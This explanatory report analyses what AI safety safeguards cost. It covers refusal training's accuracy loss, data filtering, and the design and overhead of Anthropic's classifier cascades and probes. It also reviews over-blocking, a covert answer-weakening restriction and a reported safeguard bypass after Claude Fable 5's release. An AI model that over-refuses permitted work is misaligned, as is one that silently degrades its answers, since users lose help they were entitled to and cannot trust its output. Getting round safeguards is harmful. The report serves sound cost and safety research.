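Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it adds no separate check to each request. Its main drawback can be that the model becomes less capable, an effect called the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues with the first study of this effect. By 2022, Leike was proposing ways to measure it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language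 Models* (2025) describes later work in which Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

Recent studies look at reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained one with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples. They used two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, and SafeChain, which includes long reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous questions.

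DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 60.4 percent to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy fell from 63.4 percent to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent the original model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left harmful answers at 30.8 percent. Nearly half of that 7-point loss comes from three extra wrong answers on a 30-question mathematics exam, so the estimate is imprecise. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so a budget based only on computing would have put the cost of both options near zero.

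Xie and colleagues suspected that models lose ability during safety training because the examples were written by other models in a different style from their own. They had a seven-billion-parameter model restate the examples in its own words, then trained it on those versions. Restating the examples in the DirectRefusal dataset raised the model's accuracy after training from 18.5 to 48.7 percent, while its average safety score fell only from 99.5 to 96.3. Its accuracy was still about 9 points lower than before safety training.

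| Study | Model size | Safety training | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | DirectRefusal, reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 |
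| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | STAR-1 | 65.5 | 61.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |

In the two STAR-1 rows, training on the same set of safety examples lowered one seven-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points and another's by only 4. The teams used different starting models and different exams, so a developer could not safely use either figure to forecast the loss for its own model.

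The smallest loss in the table comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who changed the training procedure itself. Training adjusts a model in many small steps. At each step, their method calculates one adjustment that would improve safety, *g*ₛ, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning:

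$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

If they do not conflict, the minimum is zero and the safety adjustment does not change. The method only approximately prevents harm to reasoning, because it treats each step as very small.

Two models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters improved slightly, and the seven-billion-parameter model's average fell by less than a point. However, the seven-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. Its average fell less because the loss was spread over five tests and small gains on three of the others offset part of it, though less than half.

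Much of the lost usefulness also came from false positives. Before safety training, the model refused 4.7 percent of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous. Afterwards it refused 47.7 percent, which extra training on harmless examples reduced to 22.3 percent. The near-perfect exam results seem to come from the version that refused 47.7 percent, because the safety scores published with them match that version. Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, since most of their questions do not resemble dangerous ones. Even so, someone looking only at the exam scores would have concluded that this safety training barely reduced the model's usefulness.

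### What it costs to filter training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material before the model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first searched every document for terms related to biological threats, and about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase contained at least two. A small classifier could then judge which of those documents to remove. The researchers estimate that the classifier used 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

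The share of machine time was probably much larger. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per parameter per token, or about 2.3 × 10²² for one of these models. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion calculations a second, training takes about 16,000 GPU-hours, and the filtering run occupied the GPUs for nearly a fifth as long. The keyword search runs on CPUs, so the GPUs may have been idle for much of that time. A company that rents by the hour would pay for the idle time too, though it could reuse the filtered data for later models.

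Filtering should take a smaller share of training compute as models grow. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training depends on both the amount of text and the size of the model. With the same text and classifier, filtering that equals 0.83 percent of training compute for a 6.9-billion-parameter model would equal about 0.08 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model.

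*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, nevertheless calls computing cost the main limitation of safety training and data filtering. The two views are compatible if they refer to decisions made at different times. Filtering data before training adds a small percentage to the cost of training, but a developer that finds a gap in the filter afterwards may have to train the model again, at more than the original cost. A separate classifier is much easier to change after release.

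O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in their filtered models, which also resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. But they had not built the models to compete with the best of that size, so small losses in a stronger model remain possible. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep more of the useful text by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

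After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computing. Scores on biology and other exams did not noticeably fall. Medicine is in one respect easier to filter than weapons research, because it has a recognisable vocabulary and plenty of text for training a classifier.

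The benefit of filtering may not last through later training. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that filtering unsafe pictures from the training data caused no systematic loss of quality. Later training made the models produce more unsafe images, even when that training used only safe pictures. A developer might then need a second safeguard that the original cost forecast left out.

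### When safeguards work together

Developers usually combine several measures. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered its training data and trained a separate safety model. They then trained the final model to imitate both the safety model and a more capable one. One reason to combine measures, given by O'Brien and colleagues, is that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

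Testing safeguards separately does not show their combined effect. If a filter wrongly blocks 2.5 percent of harmless requests and the model itself wrongly refuses 3 percent, together they could turn away between 3 and 5.5 percent, depending on how many requests trigger both. Majhi and colleagues put a simple keyword filter in front of LightGBM. Average latency fell from 49 to 32 milliseconds because the keyword filter handled about 18 percent of prompts by itself, but F1 also fell, from 0.968 to 0.909, because LightGBM could not correct the filter's mistakes on those prompts. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because even five safeguards that a developer can switch on or off separately give 32 configurations.

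## A safeguard followed from first test to live traffic: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published cost figures for Constitutional Classifiers at several points between the first prototype and use on live traffic. These filters stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. A Claude model uses the list to write example conversations, and Anthropic trains the filters on those conversations. Outsiders can compare the early cost figures with the later ones, but the systems often differed in other ways too.

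### The 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with two filters, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer, that refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had deliberately put security ahead of convenience, and they call this rate impractical. They then lengthened the list of permitted topics, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds at which the filters block. The improved version refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

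The best-known figures come from the third version. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 more refusals. Anthropic reported in its announcement that the increase was not statistically significant. This version covered only chemical weapons, so the 1.74 percent is the better starting point for judging later systems that cover all four kinds of weapon.

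The filters also affect chemists much more than the average user. In 1,000 public chatbot conversations about chemistry, the filters blocked 3.4 percent on top of the 3.6 percent that the model refused by itself. On a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions, they wrongly flagged 26 percent. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so a developer could reduce the number of mistakes by spending more on computing.

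The third version added an estimated 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, based on list prices. The researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges, which averaged about 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output. At 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for its mid-sized Sonnet models, the average exchange costs about 6.7 cents. The filters, which were versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, read all 19,930 input and output tokens at about 80 cents per million, adding 1.6 cents.

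The same method gives very different results for other conversations. If a user sends 2,000 tokens and receives 2,000 back, the model costs 3.6 cents and the filters about a third of a cent, an overhead of only 9 percent. Filters are relatively expensive when prompts are long and answers are short, because the model's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens. For the prototype, whose filters were full-sized Sonnet models, the method gives an overhead of about 89 percent.

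Anthropic's view of these figures changed within a year. The 2025 paper presents the 23.7 percent compute overhead and the 0.38-point rise in refusals as evidence that the system was practical to deploy. Its successor, by Cunningham and colleagues, cites almost the same figures and concludes that they "limited the deployment viability" of the system. By then, Anthropic had a system with lower overhead to compare it with.

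### From the paper to the first products

Anthropic first released a model with these filters, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) forecast "only moderate compute overhead" based on tests before release. Anthropic also expected false positives to affect a narrow range of traffic. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, and vetted organisations could get exemptions from some filters. The forecast therefore applied to different blocked topics, and partly to different users, from the chemical-weapons test.

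In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that false positives had fallen tenfold since the company first described the classifiers and by half since Opus 4, which implies a fivefold fall before Opus 4 came out. Anthropic did not give the underlying rates, but these reductions fit figures it published later. A fall from 0.38 to 0.073 percent is roughly fivefold, and one from 0.073 to 0.036 or 0.038 percent is roughly twofold.

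### Three changes of design

Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic replaced the two separate filters, which had a weakness because one saw only the prompt and the other only the answer. Anthropic first switched to a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. Per attempt, paid testers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often as in the old design. It cost 50 percent more to run, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well as the prompts, replacing the smaller model that had read the answers before.

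The second change was a cascade. A classifier that used about a third as much computation as the main one screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent to the main classifier. The first classifier could be oversensitive because a flag led to a second check rather than a refusal. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4.

In the third change, Anthropic replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reuses the guarded model's own internal signals. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it needs anyway to write its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

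$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The system averages the results over recent tokens so one odd word does not trigger it.

A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. If the probe flags an exchange, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates it, and the final score weights the two results almost equally. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

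| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters ("last generation") | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction in computing. That figure compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43). Compared with the two separate filters, the reduction is about 29-fold. Applying the 40-fold figure to the 23.7 percent overhead of 2025 would give 0.6 percent, which is too low.

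The larger part of the saving came from general improvements in models and software, not from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated main classifier and its more efficient software, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. Even a perfect forecast of how a cascade would perform in 2025 would therefore have missed most of the saving.

### Checking the 1 percent estimate

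In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent. If the two separate filters in the table added 23.7 percent, the final system would add 3.5 percent of that, or about 0.8 percent, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

The check assumes that the "last generation" system in the table cost the same as the system in the 2025 paper, but the two were not identical. Both filters in the paper were Haiku models, while the system in the table used a smaller model to read answers. This difference probably matters little, since answers make up only 3 percent of the tokens in the 2025 sample.

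Which model the filter guards matters more. Anthropic's 1 percent is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, but the company tested the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 23.7 percent is for an earlier Sonnet. Opus models are larger and more expensive, so the same filter adds a smaller percentage to their cost. The 1 percent is therefore a projection from one model to another. The check supports an overhead of around 1 percent, but the true figure could be, say, 0.5 or 2 percent.

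Outsiders cannot settle the question with Anthropic's actual compute figures. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of probes by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, explains that these depend on confidential details of the company's models. The study uses illustrative figures instead, such as 0.1 percent of the guarded model's compute for a probe.

### Why the cheaper cascade is more exposed to traffic

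If a cascade's first check costs *c*₁, its second check costs *c*₂ and its escalation rate is *e*, the average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

For the two-classifier cascade, set the cost of the second check at 1. The first check then costs about 1/3, and 10 percent of traffic gets both:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.433$$

The first check accounts for 77 percent of the total (0.333 ÷ 0.433), which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. If the escalation rate doubled to 20 percent, the total would rise by 23 percent, to 0.533.

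When the first check is a probe, it uses almost no compute, so almost all the added compute comes from the second check. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, so the safeguard adds about 5.5 percent of the compute needed to run the second check on all traffic. If the escalation rate doubled, the added compute would roughly double.

The formula also predicts the last row of the table. In the two-classifier cascade, the second check runs on 10 percent of traffic and accounts for 23 percent of 27.8, or about 6.4. Running it on all traffic would therefore come to about 64, and running it on 5.5 percent would come to 3.5, the published figure. Either the formula predicts live costs very well or Anthropic used the same formula to calculate the 3.5.

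| System | Cost at reported escalation rate | If the rate doubled | If every exchange escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 34 | 86 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 7 | 64 |

The probe system would still use less computing than the older cascade in every column. Its escalation rate would have to reach about 43 percent before it used as much as the cascade does at 10 percent. But its computing budget is easier to get wrong in percentage terms. A company that set aside just enough computing for 5.5 percent escalation would need twice as much if the rate reached 11 percent.

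The escalation rate can change substantially between the laboratory and live traffic, as Anthropic's own results show. On a fixed set of test exchanges, a probe cascade caught more attacks than the small classifier run on every exchange, with one hundredth of the computing. Since nearly all the computing goes to escalated exchanges, the probe must have escalated about 1 percent of them. On live traffic it escalated 5.5 percent, which implies only about an 18-fold reduction in computing. Some of the difference may have been deliberate, because a developer can lower the probe's threshold to catch more attacks. The guarded models also differed. Still, a computing budget based on the hundredfold reduction would have been too small by a factor of more than five.

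A change in the mix of customers could raise the rate again. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If a university signed up thousands of biology students, more exchanges would be escalated and the computing bill would grow, even if the second classifier refused none of those exchanges.

Google DeepMind also uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier. The combination made fewer errors than Gemini Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. This supports Anthropic's finding that probes save a lot of computing, although the error bars on the comparison were wide.

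The Gemini study also found that such a forecast can fail on long prompts, because probes trained on short prompts did badly on them. One common type raised too many false alarms, and types that average over the whole text can miss a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that handle length better, partly by taking the highest score in the text instead of an average. Training on long prompts would have raised training costs more than tenfold.

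Long prompts could increase a cascade's cost in two ways. The probe may escalate more of them (a quantity error), and the second classifier has more text to process in each (a unit-cost error). If customers began pasting in whole reports, and this doubled the escalation rate and tripled the average length of an escalated exchange, the second stage would cost about six times as much.

### How well a public dataset predicted refusals

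Anthropic set the two-filter system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. On production traffic, the two-filter system refused 0.073 percent and the exchange classifier 0.038 percent. The WildChat rate was therefore 1.4 and 2.6 times the production rate, respectively.

These errors are small compared with many in the regulatory record, and both overestimated refusals, which is the safer direction for a developer worried about annoying customers. But two systems with the same setting on WildChat had live refusal rates that differed by almost a factor of two. The WildChat tests were useful for estimating the order of magnitude of live refusal rates, but they were a poor guide to which system would refuse more.

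The cascade is harder to judge this way. Anthropic set its second classifier to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat when used alone, but in the full system that classifier received only what the first one passed on. The cascade's refusal rate on WildChat could therefore have been lower than 0.1 percent, so the gap between that figure and the 0.036 percent on live traffic is not purely a forecasting error.

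Sharma and colleagues set looser limits for the 2025 system. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals in multi-turn WildChat conversations, and false positives on single questions could not exceed 5 percent. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 points, so the first limit would have been a close forecast and the second about 13 times too high. Forecasts from the same public dataset can differ widely depending on which part the forecaster uses.

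Live refusal rates also depend on when and where a company measures them. According to an appendix note in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, the production refusal rates come from the first week after each system went live. The four systems did not all guard the same model, so they may have faced different customers. The difference between 0.036 and 0.050 percent could come from the traffic as easily as from the design.

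Most of the fall in refusals came before the redesign. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. The two-filter system, which kept the original design, had already achieved 93 percent of that drop by reaching 0.073 percent. The final system refused more than either of the two before it. Its main advantages were that it needed less computing power and resisted attacks better. Better training data and thresholds probably did more than the redesign to reduce refusals.

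Even the starting point of that drop is uncertain. The 0.38 figure is an increase in refused conversations for a system limited to chemical weapons, while the 0.05 percent is a share of queries for a system covering four kinds of weapon. The drop would be 97 percent if measured from the 1.74 percent that an earlier system with the broader scope refused.

### What a month of shadow deployment could reveal

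Anthropic ran the final system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and measured the two rates that laboratory tests had predicted least reliably. The escalation rate, the share of queries sent to a second check, was 5.5 percent, and the refusal rate was 0.05 percent. Chance affects these results much less than the 0.38 figure, because a month of live traffic contains far more cases than the 5,000 conversations behind that figure.

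A developer can use a shadow deployment to test several thresholds with little extra work. It can record the probe's score for every exchange, then calculate how many exchanges would have been escalated at each threshold. This lets it choose a threshold that fits its computing budget before launch.

The 0.05 percent includes any correct refusals, and separating those from mistakes takes human review or another model. If 400 of the 500 refusals per million were mistakes, honest users would be wrongly refused four times as often as if 100 were.

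The month's results also excluded the cost of people's reactions to being blocked, since the system blocked nobody. A user who rephrases a refused question three times triggers at least three more checks, and attackers who find ways around a filter may force Anthropic to retrain it. Anthropic studied attacks separately, using paid testers.

The traffic in the test may have been less likely than usual to trigger the new filter. Sonnet 4.5 already had earlier filters when the test began. Anthropic let users who triggered them continue with the older Sonnet 4, and customers in biology and cybersecurity could apply for exemptions. Some of the people most likely to trigger a new filter may therefore have been using another model or working under an exemption. December also includes holidays, when students and laboratories probably send fewer technical questions.

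A shadow deployment measures the cost of one set of rules on one model's traffic. Its results would have been most useful for predicting Sonnet 4.5's costs in January 2026 under the same rules. They were a much weaker guide to the costs for Anthropic's later models, especially after the company broadened its classifiers in 2026 to block most biology questions.

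## Costs that appeared after release: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that it knew would catch many harmless requests. Over the next three months, it made a hidden restriction visible, tightened its cybersecurity filter after the US government intervened, loosened its biology filter and then the cybersecurity one, and revised its data storage rules. Announcements, complaints and outside tests from this period show the costs of safeguards in use in unusual detail, though most of the numbers come from Anthropic.

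### What Anthropic expected in June

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of security organisations with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic estimated from early data that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback. It told customers that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

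Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a dangerous request. It also limits the harm from some attacks, because a trick that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. However, the classifier also flags programmers' ordinary questions when they fall inside the margin.

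In the month before launch, Anthropic also transferred people from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. Because these people were already on the payroll, a budget that counted only new hiring would have shown no cost and missed the work that their old teams postponed or dropped.

### How 5 percent of sessions can become 64 percent

A forecast per session depends on how long sessions are. Suppose that the average session has ten requests, that the classifiers flag 5 percent of such sessions, and that they flag each request independently. The rate per request, *r*, is then

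$$r = 1 - 0.95^{1/10} = 0.0051,$$

or 0.51 percent. A software agent may make 200 requests in one session. The chance that the classifiers flag at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

One flag can also affect later requests, because the conversation stays on Opus after a fallback until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The last column below shows the average share of requests that Opus would answer if no users switched back.

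| Requests in session | Chance of at least one flag | Share of requests answered by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 3% |
| 50 | 23% | 12% |
| 200 | 64% | 38% |

In the longest sessions, the classifiers flag about one request in 200, but the weaker model does more than a third of the work. A company that used Fable mainly for long agent tasks could therefore lose far more than the 5 percent figure suggests.

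Real flags cluster in certain projects, such as those involving security code, which would lower the 64 percent. But the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and long sessions usually contain more of both, which would raise it.

The average also does not show how the flags are distributed among users. A rate of 5 percent of all sessions could mean that every user loses one session in twenty or that one user in twenty loses every session. Reports from June suggest that the burden was concentrated. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Such experiences do not contradict the forecast, because security professionals make up a small part of Anthropic's traffic. Anthropic's August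 and September announcements did not settle whether the forecast was right, because they reported percentage reductions rather than the new share of sessions flagged.

### The hidden restriction

One of the launch restrictions deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. By the next day, Anthropic had agreed to make the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

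The 0.03 percent figure may have been accurate, but it counted only the requests for which Fable would weaken its answers. Anyone working on AI who received a poor answer now had to wonder whether the model was incapable or had weakened its response. That doubt also affected the many users whose answers had not been weakened. Anthropic itself said it had misjudged the tradeoff, so it had made an error and not just accepted a known downside.

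Critics also raised costs that can't be measured by counting requests. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

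Making the restriction visible may have increased false positives. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more of them while the company refined its classifiers. One possible reason is that people trying to evade a filter can learn from a notice which wording failed, so a visible filter may have to cover more variations of a forbidden request than a hidden one. The restriction now covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and the infrastructure for training large models, and flagged requests go to the newer Claude Opus 5.

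### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had reached only into the safety margin.

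A wide margin may make such alarms more common. Blocking more harmless behaviour creates more ways to unblock something harmless, and outsiders cannot easily tell a minor bypass from a serious one. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

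Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Anthropic had promised subscribers the model at no extra charge until 22 June, but they got about three days of it before the suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concluded that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

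An ordinary estimate of a classifier's running cost would not include a government suspension. A forecaster could have added the expected cost of a suspension, but had no past cases for estimating its probability. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the change, so it knowingly accepted the additional false positives. The June forecast could not have included them because the classifier did not yet exist.

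Within days, users complained that the model had become worse, saying that it blocked basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, explains that the model had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had blocked most biology since launch, so some users were probably noticing an existing restriction that they had had only three days to discover.

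The suspension also led to new continuing costs for Anthropic that a fallback rate does not measure. The company promised a 24-hour team to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, opened a programme for researchers to submit them, and committed staff and computing power to joint work with the government.

### What the later updates changed

By the time Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in early August, the over-blocking had become a running joke, and harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell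 by about 85 percent.

How much a customer gained depended on why the safeguards had been triggering. If biology caused a share *b* of a product's fallbacks, and nothing else changed, the total fell by

$$0.85 \times b.$$

Total fallbacks would fall by 68 percent in a health information service where biology caused 80 percent of them, but by only 8.5 percent in a coding tool where biology caused 10 percent, which the tool's users might not notice. Dividing the percentage fall in a product's total fallbacks by 0.85 gives the share that biology had caused.

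Anthropic has also used the 85 percent figure for two different quantities. In August, it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* used it for the fall in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two quantities differ because the new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. If 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch involved such research and remain blocked, an 85 percent fall in the total would leave 15 fallbacks, 5 of them harmless. Harmless fallbacks would then have fallen from 90 to 5, or by 94 percent.

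Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported 60 percent fewer false positives and around 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this reduction came from a looser policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic now lets Fable search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code.

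Anthropic's comparison of interventions in Claude Code may also overstate the improvement since launch, because the baseline was "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which by then probably included the stricter July classifier. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60 percent cut would bring them down to 60, which is 40 percent below the launch level.

Increases in model capability can also undo some of the progress in reducing false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers. A forecast that assumed false positives would fall steadily as engineers gained experience would not account for this.

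In November, Anthropic kept strong safeguards on Fable and directed organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to expanded programmes for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The help page for Fable 5.2 still describes the blocks as "intentionally broad", tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect many fallbacks, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

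Each biology fallback probably hurts users less than it did in June, because these requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity fallbacks still go to Opus 4.8. A developer can reduce the harm from false positives by sending flagged requests to a better model, even without improving its classifier.

Some false positives also cost customers money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before Fable starts to answer. It says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and reports that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. At Fable 5.2's standard price of 8 dollars per million input tokens, a blocked biology request with 100,000 tokens of documents would cost 80 cents. If the request then goes to Opus, Anthropic charges separately for that answer but credits part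 of the cost of processing the same input again.

### Scores with and without the safeguards

Independent testers could measure some of the lost performance directly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several of them dealt with Fable 5's fallbacks before the suspension. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 also include a comparison with Mythos 5.1, the same model with lighter safeguards.

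| Test | Score with fallback | Comparison score | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (mixed professional tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% | Flagged tasks count as failures |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | Flagged tasks count as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam (long agent tasks) | 22.0% | 22.8% | Only tasks that Fable completed alone |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding), Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% | Mythos 5.1 |

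The first two rows come from the testing company Vals AI. Counting flagged tasks as failures lowered Fable's score by only 0.22 points on the company's broad index, but by 37.6 points on the science test, where Fable dropped from second place to 94th. That whole gap comes from questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6 percent of the test.

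How much a customer loses depends partly on whether fallback is on. It is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but software companies that connect to the model directly must turn it on. The classifier would block more than a third of a company's graduate-level science questions in either case. Opus would answer the blocked questions if fallback were on, but otherwise the company would get no answer to them.

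On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent for tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6 percent for tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the 5.2-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much the safeguards lowered the pass rate. The testers also put the share of diverted tasks at about 35 percent, but the reported combined score of 22.0 percent implies a share of about 15 percent.

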